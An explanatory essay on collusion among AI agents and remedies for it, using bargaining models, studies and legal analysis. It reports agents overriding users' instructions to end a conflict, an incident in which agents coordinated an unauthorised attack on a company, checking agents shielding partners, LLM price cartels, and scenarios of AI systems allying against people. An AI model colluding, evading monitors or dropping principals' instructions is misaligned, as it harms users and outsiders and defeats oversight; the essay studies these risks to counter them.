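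An agreement that ends a conflict between agents can be better for their users than the conflict but much worse than asking the users what they want. Suppose conversion to their preferred language is worth 10 to the Rust user, 10 to the Go user and 40 to the TypeScript user, and an endless conflict is worth nothing to anyone. Letting Rust win is a Pareto improvement on the conflict, since the Rust user gains 10 and the others lose nothing. But if the agents had stopped and asked, the users could have chosen TypeScript. Even after subtracting 6 for delays, their total would have been 34 instead of 10, enough to compensate the Rust and Go users.

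*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?*, a commentary on the experiment, objects that the power to decide whether the work was acceptable passed from the users to the agents. It also notes that the researchers created the conflict deliberately and gave the agents administrator rights, a combination that should be rare in ordinary use. The 98% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often such conflicts would arise or end well in practice. Anthropic says behaviour it had seen in real deployments inspired the test, but all the agents were copies of one model.

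### Oversight of a group

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond show that a group of agents can resist correction even if each member is corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct it or shut it down (cited in Anderson, *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, 2026). One of Anderson's cases is the July 2026 incident in which a large group of OpenAI agents coordinated, without permission, to attack the AI company Hugging Face.

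Anderson also describes a dilemma for developers. Agents that readily give up their own task for a group's plan are more likely to join in collusion, but agents that hold firmly to their task are more likely to escalate a conflict and resist correction. The losers' concession in Anthropic's contest illustrates this dilemma, because it ended the sabotage but also set aside what two users had asked for.

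An analyst can test whether a checking arrangement still works by planting known faults. Suppose a checker catches 95 of 100 planted faults in a stranger's work but only 60 of 100 in the work of a long-standing partner. That difference is far too large to be due to chance, and it shows that the checker's approvals of its partner's work are much less reliable, even if no message mentions a deal. The analyst should use the same faults in both cases and make sure the checker has enough evidence to find them.

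To test a group, the analyst can tell one agent to stop and see whether the group's work on that task also stops. The logs should show whether the agents asked a person before they dropped or changed an instruction. The commentary on Anthropic's experiment recommends checking whether the agents' messages arrived, whether the agents acted together, and whether the result was still what the user wanted. According to the commentary, stronger models will probably be better at communication and joint action, but there is no reason why the results should automatically stay closer to what users want.

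### When all people are outsiders

Some researchers worry about the same problem on a much larger scale. If AI systems become far more capable than people and can gain by agreeing among themselves, they might leave people out. According to bargaining theory, people would then get only what they could secure by refusing to take part or by offering something the systems want.

Suppose two AI systems and the people they deal with can produce 100 together. At first, the systems need people for electricity, chips and legal permission, so the systems would get nothing without people, while people could get 40 without the systems. If the two sides split the surplus of 60 equally, people get 70. Later, the systems can produce 90 without people, and people alone can get only 5. The surplus from including people is now 5, so people get only 7.5. Their share falls because their disagreement point, which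 is what they would get without a deal, is worse and the systems' is better, not because they deserve less.

This calculation assumes that the AI systems act together and give no weight to what happens to people. If developers had succeeded in making a system care about people, it would count people's losses as its own.

#### Conflicting goals among AI systems

AI systems that do not share people's goals may not share each other's either, so people might hope to play them off against each other. If any two of the three parties in the example could produce 90, people would be as good a partner for each AI system as the other AI system would be.

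*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that this hope is mistaken. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks. The essay mentions that such systems might reason alike, inspect each other's code or build a successor that serves a weighted mix of their goals, but its main argument doesn't depend on these possibilities. It argues that parties that can negotiate with each other faster and more often have more chances to protect their interests, so the terms tend to favour them.

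The essay illustrates this with a tribe whose land two rival colonial powers want. The tribe offers to help one power against the other. But the two powers meet each other far more often than they meet the tribe, so the other soon learns of the offer. It makes the first power a better offer, and they divide the land. The powers still hate each other, but that does not protect the tribe.

A commenter on the essay replies that systems which partly share people's goals would have a natural reason to unite around those goals, while the rest would have only their opposition in common. The commenter compares this to the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War. The argument holds only if some powerful systems partly share people's goals, can recognise one another, and are together strong enough to matter.

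In Andon Labs' vending-machine simulation, current models from different developers formed cartels despite their competing interests, but the cartels often broke down. Such breakdowns protect people less when the harm is permanent, because an agreement to seize control of something would only have to last until the agents had seized it.

#### Offering better terms

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholars Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein model people and a misaligned AI system as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does best by disabling the other, even though the conflict harms both. Salib and Goldstein argue that the law could change these incentives by giving AI systems certain rights, such as the right to make contracts and hold property.

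Suppose, for example, that each side gets 3 if neither attacks and 1 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Attacking is then better whatever the other side does. Now suppose rights make trade possible, and trade is worth another 2 to each side as long as neither attacks. Peace then gives each side 5, while attacking a peaceful partner still gives only 4, so neither side gains by attacking one. Each would still attack if it expected the other to, so trade helps only if each side trusts the other not to attack.

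The proposal assumes that people have something to sell that an AI system cannot take more easily by force, and that each side believes the other will respect the rights it grants. Growing AI capabilities threaten both assumptions. If the value of a first strike rises from 4 to 6, trade worth 2 no longer prevents it, and people who foresee this may want to strike while they are still stronger. The terms would have to keep improving for the side gaining power.

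#### Setting agents' interests against each other

People can also design the situation so that AI systems do not benefit from agreements with each other. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, the researcher Eric Drexler considers what would make collusion a losing strategy even for a purely self-interested superintelligent system. Drawing on his earlier work, he argues that people can readily avoid collusion among systems that only answer questions, and can therefore use such systems to work on AI safety.

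Adding checkers can make it unprofitable for the checked agent to buy their silence. In the checking example, suppose four checkers examine the same work, and the first to report a fault earns 10. Each can earn 10 by reporting if the others stay silent, so the checked agent would have to pay each of them at least 10. The total of 40 is more than the 30 it would lose if the fault were reported. The principal has removed the incentive to bribe without raising the reward, although it now pays for four checks instead of one.

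This works only if the checkers decide separately. Suppose all four are copies of one model, and each expects the others to do whatever it does. If they all report, each has a one-in-four chance of being first and earns 2.5 on average. Paying them 5 each would then be enough to keep them silent, and would cost the checked agent only 20. Anderson recommends that monitors always be different models from the agents they watch, ideally from different families. Different models can still learn to cooperate, as Cahyono's mixed pairs did, so the principal has to test their independence.

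Designers of such schemes have the advantage of moving first because they choose which systems run, what each can see and how each earns its reward. That advantage depends on people keeping control of those choices, so the schemes are most credible for systems that people can still replace or switch off, and least credible for systems that no longer need people.

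## Change the rules so that outsiders count

Agreements that harm outsiders often go ahead because the parties do not bear the harm. Lawmakers, marketplace operators and developers can change this by letting outsiders bargain, charging the parties for the harm, building agents that give weight to it, or making the agreement harder to reach.

### Give outsiders a seat

If the three sellers in the sellers' market supply 12 units, the price equals their cost of 10 per unit. The sellers earn nothing and the buyers gain 72, the largest total the two sides can reach. The sellers would agree to this only if the buyers paid them, for example through a membership fee that gives access to the low price.

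The size of that payment depends on what happens without a deal. The table covers the case where the two sides split the gain from a deal equally.

| If talks fail | Sellers without a deal | Buyers without a deal | Sellers with a deal | Buyers with a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers act as one | 36 | 18 | 45 | 27 |
| Sellers compete | 27 | 40.5 | 29.25 | 42.75 |

Both deals lead to 12 units and a total of 72, but buyers pay 15.75 more if the sellers are free to act as a single seller. The buyers then end up with less than the 40.5 they would get from ordinary competition with no deal.

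Bargaining can also make a cartel more attractive. Forming one raises the sellers' joint profit by 9 if nobody bargains with them and by 15.75 if buyers do, so letting buyers bargain is a poor substitute for a rule against cartels.

#### Coase's argument

The idea that bargaining can deal with harm to others comes from the economist Coase (1960). His example in *The Problem of Social Cost* is a rancher whose cattle damage a farmer's crops. Galiani works through a numerical version in *AI at Your Side*, where each steer sells for $300 and does $100 of damage. The fourth steer costs $250 to raise, so it earns the rancher $50, and the fifth earns nothing.

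If the rancher is liable for the damage, he will not keep a fourth steer. If he is not liable, the farmer can pay him between $50 and $100 to give it up. The rancher ends up with three steers either way, and the liability rule affects only who pays.

This result assumes that rights are clear and that reaching and enforcing a deal costs nothing. When a harm affects thousands of people, finding them all and agreeing on terms usually costs more than a deal is worth. Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, hopes that AI agents will remove most of this cost. In one of his examples, a delivery truck is due to use a street where a child with asthma lives. The residents' agents set a price for entering, and the truck's agent either pays it or chooses another route. In another example, the agents of 10,000 residents form a coalition almost instantly and name a price for accepting more pollution from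 a factory.

In a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, Obadia (2026) also expects AI to collapse the costs of finding partners, negotiating and enforcing agreements. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity*, agree that these costs will fall but caution that this may not make markets more efficient. They see a particular risk where agents' actions affect one another, where some know more than others, and where agents serve their principals imperfectly.

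Faster negotiation does not give anyone a reason to be honest. Suppose a project is worth 120 to a developer, who needs the consent of three homeowners who would accept 10, 20 and 30. To remove the gain from exaggerating, Krier suggests that owners privately state their minimum and that software makes a single offer at a common price. The most reluctant owner can still gain by exaggerating, because the common price has to meet that owner's stated minimum. An honest answer sets the price at 30 each. If that owner claims to need 39, the total is 117, the developer still accepts, and the owner gains 9. Krier also proposes a fee that rises with the price an owner demands, which discourages exaggeration but also charges people who do value their homes highly.

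Outsiders may also let others pay. A buyer that contributes nothing to the sellers' compensation still gets the lower price, unless the sellers can restrict it to members. Giving outsiders a seat therefore works best when they are few or already organised, and when everyone can measure the harm. One sign of failure is that parties start threatening harm they would not otherwise have caused, to get paid for stopping.

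#### A three-party deal that keeps breaking

Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen showed in 1981 that bargaining can fail even when it costs nothing. In their example, two factories, A and B, pollute the air around a laundry, C:

| Who agrees | Profit per period |
|---|---|
| Nobody | A 3,000, B 8,000, C 24,000 |
| A and B | 15,000 together |
| A and C | 31,000 together |
| B and C | 36,000 together |
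| All three | 40,000 together |

The firms' total is highest, at 40,000, if both factories close and C pays them for it. But giving every pair at least what it could earn on its own would take half of the pairs' combined 82,000, or 41,000. The core is therefore empty, as Guzzini and Palestrini (2009) confirm in *The empty core in the Coase theorem*, so under any division some pair can gain by dropping the third firm. For example, if A gets 4,750, B gets 9,750 and C keeps 25,500, B and C can gain 750 by dropping A.

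The problem disappears if the factories are liable for the pollution. C can then make them close without paying them. They could offer C at most 15,000 to stay open, but their pollution would cost C 16,000. In this case, the starting rights determine both who pays and whether the efficient deal is stable.

In *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core*, Coase accepted the arithmetic but rejected the conclusion. He calculated that if the firms kept switching partners, their average profits would settle at about 4,333, 9,333 and 25,333. Each firm earns more under the three-way deal, so all three have reason to accept penalties for breaking it. In his illustration, a factory that reopens pays 10,000 per period, and C pays 20,000 per period to any firm it leaves out. Much smaller penalties would be enough, because with the division above, no pair can gain more than 750 by leaving.

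This reply is convincing where someone can enforce the penalties, but cheaper bargaining may make things worse where nobody can. Guzzini and Palestrini show that a fixed cost for each deal makes an empty core less likely. In this example, a cost of 2,000 per deal would make the three-way agreement stable, and AI agents that cut the cost to almost nothing would make it unstable again. The effect reverses if the cost rises steeply with the number of parties, because the largest agreement then has the highest cost.

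Guzzini and Palestrini also find that the three-way agreement can last if breaking a deal makes a firm's later deals more expensive to make, although the firms might still never reach it. Lasting identities and a shared record of breaches could likewise make later deals more expensive for AI agents that break one.

#### Losses that pass between firms

Bargaining also fails if the people who bear the loss take no part in it. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) makes this argument about firms that replace workers with AI. Displaced workers spend less, which reduces sales at every firm in the industry, including those that laid nobody off.

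Suppose a task costs 100 with a worker and 30 with AI, so automating it saves 70. The displaced worker recovers 30% of the lost wage and would have spent half of the remaining 70 on the industry's products, so demand falls by 35. If seven firms share that loss equally, the one that automates loses only 5. If the cost of fitting AI into the business rises steadily from zero for the first task to 100 for the last, each firm automates 65% of its tasks. All seven would earn more if they all stopped at 35%.

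A firm's own workers can bargain for severance pay, which reduces the problem because the workers spend part of that money. But the owners of rival firms bear most of the loss in demand, and they have no part in those talks. An agreement among six of the seven firms is not enough either. The six would cut automation to 40%, while the seventh would stay at 65% and gain almost twice as much from automation as each of the six.

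Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that the full agreement would not form even if negotiating cost nothing. Each firm does best by automating 65% whatever the others do, firms cannot verify how much their rivals automate, and layoffs are hard to reverse. AI auditors might be able to verify how much each firm automates, and a binding contract could then change the outcome. The payoffs have the same structure as those in Ray's model of pollution control, where seven agents fail to reach full agreement but eight succeed.

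The argument also depends on displaced workers losing some of their income, at least for a time. If they quickly find new jobs at the same pay, demand does not fall. If the new jobs pay more, firms automate too little, because each ignores the extra sales its rivals gain.

### Charge for the harm

A charge can work without an agreement among everyone affected. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose taxing each automated task by the amount it causes other firms to lose, which is 30 in the example. A firm then gains 70 − 30 − 5 = 35 from automating a task, before the cost of fitting AI into the business, so it chooses to stop at 35%. A government can demand payroll and purchasing records that rivals cannot see, and can spend the tax revenue on retraining.

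Such a tax suits activities that are useful in moderation, such as automating tasks or sending requests to a shared system. Its main drawback is that someone has to measure both the activity and the harm. If the tax is too low, the activity barely falls, and firms that can disguise the activity will report less of it without doing less.

#### How large a fine has to be

A fine suits agreements that should not exist. Each member of the full cartel earns 12 per period instead of 9, a gain of 3. If investigators have a 25% chance of uncovering the agreement, the fine has to exceed 12 (3 / 0.25) for every period the agreement lasted to deter members.

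This is as much as a member's entire profit, and a firm that has paid its profits out to its owners may not have the money. Raising the fine does not deter a firm that could not pay it, so better detection may be more useful. Doubling the chance of detection to 50% halves the necessary fine. The fine also has to fall on the firm that chose the agent and its instructions, since an agent owns nothing and its owner can replace it.

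Sellers may respond by colluding less openly. If each supplies 2.5 units instead of 2, its gain falls to 2.25 per period. If the lower price also cuts the chance of detection to 10%, the fine would have to exceed 22.5 per period to deter them. Prices that settle just below the level that triggers an investigation are a sign of this. If fines apply too broadly, firms may stop their agents from discussing anything with competitors, including security flaws that affect them all.

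#### What competition law covers

Competition law punishes anticompetitive agreements, and its main provisions make no exception for software. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition.

According to Prompers, Ford and Plötz, competition lawyers writing for the law firm Linklaters, a company cannot escape liability just because an algorithm made the decision. They expect regulators to examine how the company designed and supervised its system, and whether it could reasonably have predicted or prevented the outcome. A firm whose agent negotiated minimum prices in a private channel, as Anthropic's agents did, would therefore be at serious risk of liability even if no employee knew.

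The law has a gap when agents never communicate. If one seller raises its price and the others independently decide to follow, there may be no agreement to punish, although buyers pay the same as they would under a cartel. In Lee's experiment, several groups of language models kept prices high in this way. Prompers and colleagues warn that such signalling could still amount to unlawful collusion in concentrated markets, so firms cannot be sure what is legal.

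California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, addresses a related problem. It covers pricing software that two or more firms use and that draws on competitors' data. The law prohibits using such software as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or coercing others to adopt the prices it recommends. It does not appear to cover separate agents that simply learn to follow one another's public prices.

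Prompers and colleagues advise companies to build compliance into their agents from the start, monitor prompts and training data, and run audits. The most useful audit for parallel pricing would test the agent in a simulated market, because its messages may contain nothing suspicious.

### Build agents that give weight to others

An agent that cares about outsiders may avoid harming them even when nobody is watching. The amount of weight it gives them matters. Suppose the three sellers act as one and count each unit of buyers' surplus as w units of profit. They maximise

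Q × (12 − Q) + w × Q²/2,

which peaks at Q = 12/(2 − w). With a weight of ½, they sell 8 units, fewer than the 9 they would sell without any agreement. The weight has to reach ⅔ merely to undo the harm from the cartel, and 1 to reach the efficient 12 units.

Sellers that remain separate need to give buyers much less weight. If each maximises its own profit plus a third of the buyers' surplus, each supplies 4 units and the price falls to cost. Agents that care about outsiders are therefore more useful alongside competition than as a replacement for it.

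A firm might even profit from being the only one to deploy such an agent. With a weight of ⅓, its agent would supply about 5.5 units, the other two sellers would cut back to about 2.2 each, and the firm's profit would rise from 9 to 11.9. This advantage depends on rivals selling less in response, and it disappears once they deploy similar agents.

#### What prosocial agents achieve

Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* that good rules cannot replace agents that care about others. They define a prosocial agent as one that maximises its own payoff plus λ times the total payoff of all the players. Their theorem covers contracts whose terms must be the same in some different situations. For example, a contract may require two firms' agents to work on a software project with no way to check how hard they work. If, in some of these situations, no equilibrium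 among self-interested agents gives the highest total payoff, every available contract loses some value on average. Sufficiently prosocial agents do have an equilibrium that gives the highest total payoff.

The theorem is sound, but its conclusion adds little to its assumption that no available contract can make the best outcome an equilibrium in those situations. Its practical importance depends on how often that assumption holds. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not apply when contracts can cover everything that matters.

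They tested the idea on five language models in a prisoner's dilemma where each agent also chose a level of effort that the contract could not detect. The table shows how often the agents reached the highest total payoff, averaged across the models.

| Instruction to the agents | No contract | Contract without enforcement | Enforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise your own payoff | 0% | 10% | 39% |
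| Neither instruction | 9% | 89% | 87% |
| Maximise the group's total | 99.5% | 100% | 99.9% |

With an enforced contract, the self-interested agents cooperated in 82% of games, but often with low effort. The problem had shifted to effort, which the contract did not cover. If results improve on what a contract measures while unmeasured quality falls, the same shift is probably happening.

The bottom row mainly shows that models follow an instruction to maximise the group's total. It does not show that developers can train them to keep caring about others when their principals want something else. The middle row is more encouraging for contracts, since agents given neither instruction did well once they had a contract. Without a contract, though, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest of the five, behaved as if it gave others little or no weight.

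In a second test, five agents fished a shared pond whose stock could run out. The fish lasted about four months longer on average when all five agents were prosocial than when all five were self-interested. But a single selfish agent could cause the stock to collapse, and it tended to gain more than the others. Prosocial agents therefore need a way to recognise and exclude selfish ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents could inspect one another's code, but this would face the same difficulties as other devices that rely on readable code.

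The agents' own contracts were also flawed. The contracts often set fishing limits well below what the pond could sustain, and when an enforced contract was clearly inefficient, the agents renegotiated it in only 12% of rounds.

#### Prosocial towards whom

Huang and colleagues count only the players' payoffs. This makes their definition risky in a market, because sellers that care about one another but not about buyers are worse for buyers than selfish sellers. If the three sellers are the players and λ is 1, each supplies 2.4 units and the price rises from 13 to 14.8. As λ grows, the sellers approach the full cartel without making an agreement.

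A developer who trains agents to be cooperative should therefore test them in games where cooperation harms someone who is not playing. If the agents still cooperate, the training has taught them to care about their partners, and outsiders may be worse off for it.

### Have agents simulate consent

An agent often cannot ask everyone its decision affects. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that the agent estimate what those people would agree to if they could bargain. They offer Nash's product of gains, extended to everyone affected, as one way to define the ideal agreement. Because a full simulation takes time and computing power, they recommend that the agent follow ordinary rules in familiar cases and simulate bargaining when a case is unusual or the stakes are high.

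In one case from their experiment, an agent that could not reach a research collaborator had to decide whether to open the collaborator's protected file without permission. Following the rule was right in easy cases, but in hard cases breaking it would have benefited everyone, including the person it protected. Models told to follow rules used little computation but often got the hard cases wrong. Models told to simulate bargaining were almost always right but used the most computation. Models allowed to choose their method fell between the two in both accuracy and computation. The researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, using simulated bargaining as the standard for hard cases. The experiment therefore shows that models can apply the method, but not that real people would consent.

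In the dataset example, the people in the records lose 80, more than the 60 that A, B and C could pay them, so they would refuse and, by this method, the agent should not go ahead.

In the sellers' market, the answer depends on the baseline. If the baseline is competition, buyers would refuse the cartel because it costs them 22.5. But if the baseline is an existing cartel and buyers have no way to pay the sellers, the sellers would refuse any increase in supply. Levine and colleagues use a baseline without cooperation, which here means competition. An agent joining an established market could easily use current prices instead.

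The outcome also depends on whom the agent counts as a party. If buyers can pay and the simulation treats sellers as one party and buyers as another, each side gets half of the 4.5 gain over competition. If it counts the three sellers and 97 buyers separately, the buyers together get 97% of the gain.

A self-interested agent can abuse the method by assuming that outsiders would agree to whatever suits it. Someone independent should therefore ask a sample of the affected people about some of the agent's decisions. If many reject terms the agent predicted they would accept, the simulation has failed. For large or irreversible harms, getting their actual consent is worth the delay.

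### Restrict channels, memory or shared models

Making agreements harder to reach doesn't require changing what agents want, but it also prevents useful agreements. Suppose that blocking private messages lowers the chance of a full cartel from 90% to 40%. The cartel costs sellers and buyers a combined 13.5 per period, so the block saves them 6.75 per period on average. If the sellers' agents also use those messages to share delivery vans, and sharing saves more than 6.75 per period, the block does more harm than good overall. Buyers might still prefer it, because it saves them 11.25 per period on average.

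A marketplace can reduce this cost by limiting what agents discuss. A form with fields for delivery dates and van space lets them share vans but leaves no obvious place to propose a price. The operator could also read any free-text messages, although Prompers and colleagues warn that hidden instructions in digital content could carry covert signals between rivals' agents. If prices rise while the messages look harmless, the restriction is probably not working.

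In Cahyono's experiment, once the reward for mutual approval had stopped, wiping the agents' memory ended the habit. But a wipe would also erase what an agent has learned about unreliable suppliers or earlier mistakes. A narrower restriction would let agents remember the task but not how a particular partner behaved. This would make cartels harder to sustain, but also honest long-term agreements, because both rely on remembering breaches.

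Restricting firms' use of the same model has less predictable effects, since mixing models did not reliably lower prices in Lee's experiment. Requiring different models also forces some firms to use one that suits them less well. A regulator should therefore test a combination of models before requiring it, and again after updates.

### Match the remedy to the failure

Contracts and mediators are missing from the table because they make harmful agreements as binding as useful ones.

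| What goes wrong | Remedy to try first | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| A few identifiable outsiders bear a measurable harm | Give them a seat, with penalties for breaking the deal | Parties threaten new harm in order to be paid |
| Each of many firms or people bears a small part of the harm | Tax the activity | The activity falls only in the records |
| Parties hide an agreement that should not exist | Fine the principals and improve detection | Prices settle just below the level that triggers an investigation |
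| Sellers follow one another's prices without an agreement | Test agents in a simulated market, then change models or limit data on rivals | Prices rise again as the agents adapt |
| A contract cannot observe what matters | Use agents that give weight to everyone affected | Unmeasured quality falls, or one selfish agent takes most of the gain |
| An agent has to act before it can ask | Simulate consent and check a sample with real people | People reject terms that the agent expected them to accept |
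| A checking agent protects the agent it checks | Reward confirmed faults and audit approvals | Planted faults pass unreported |
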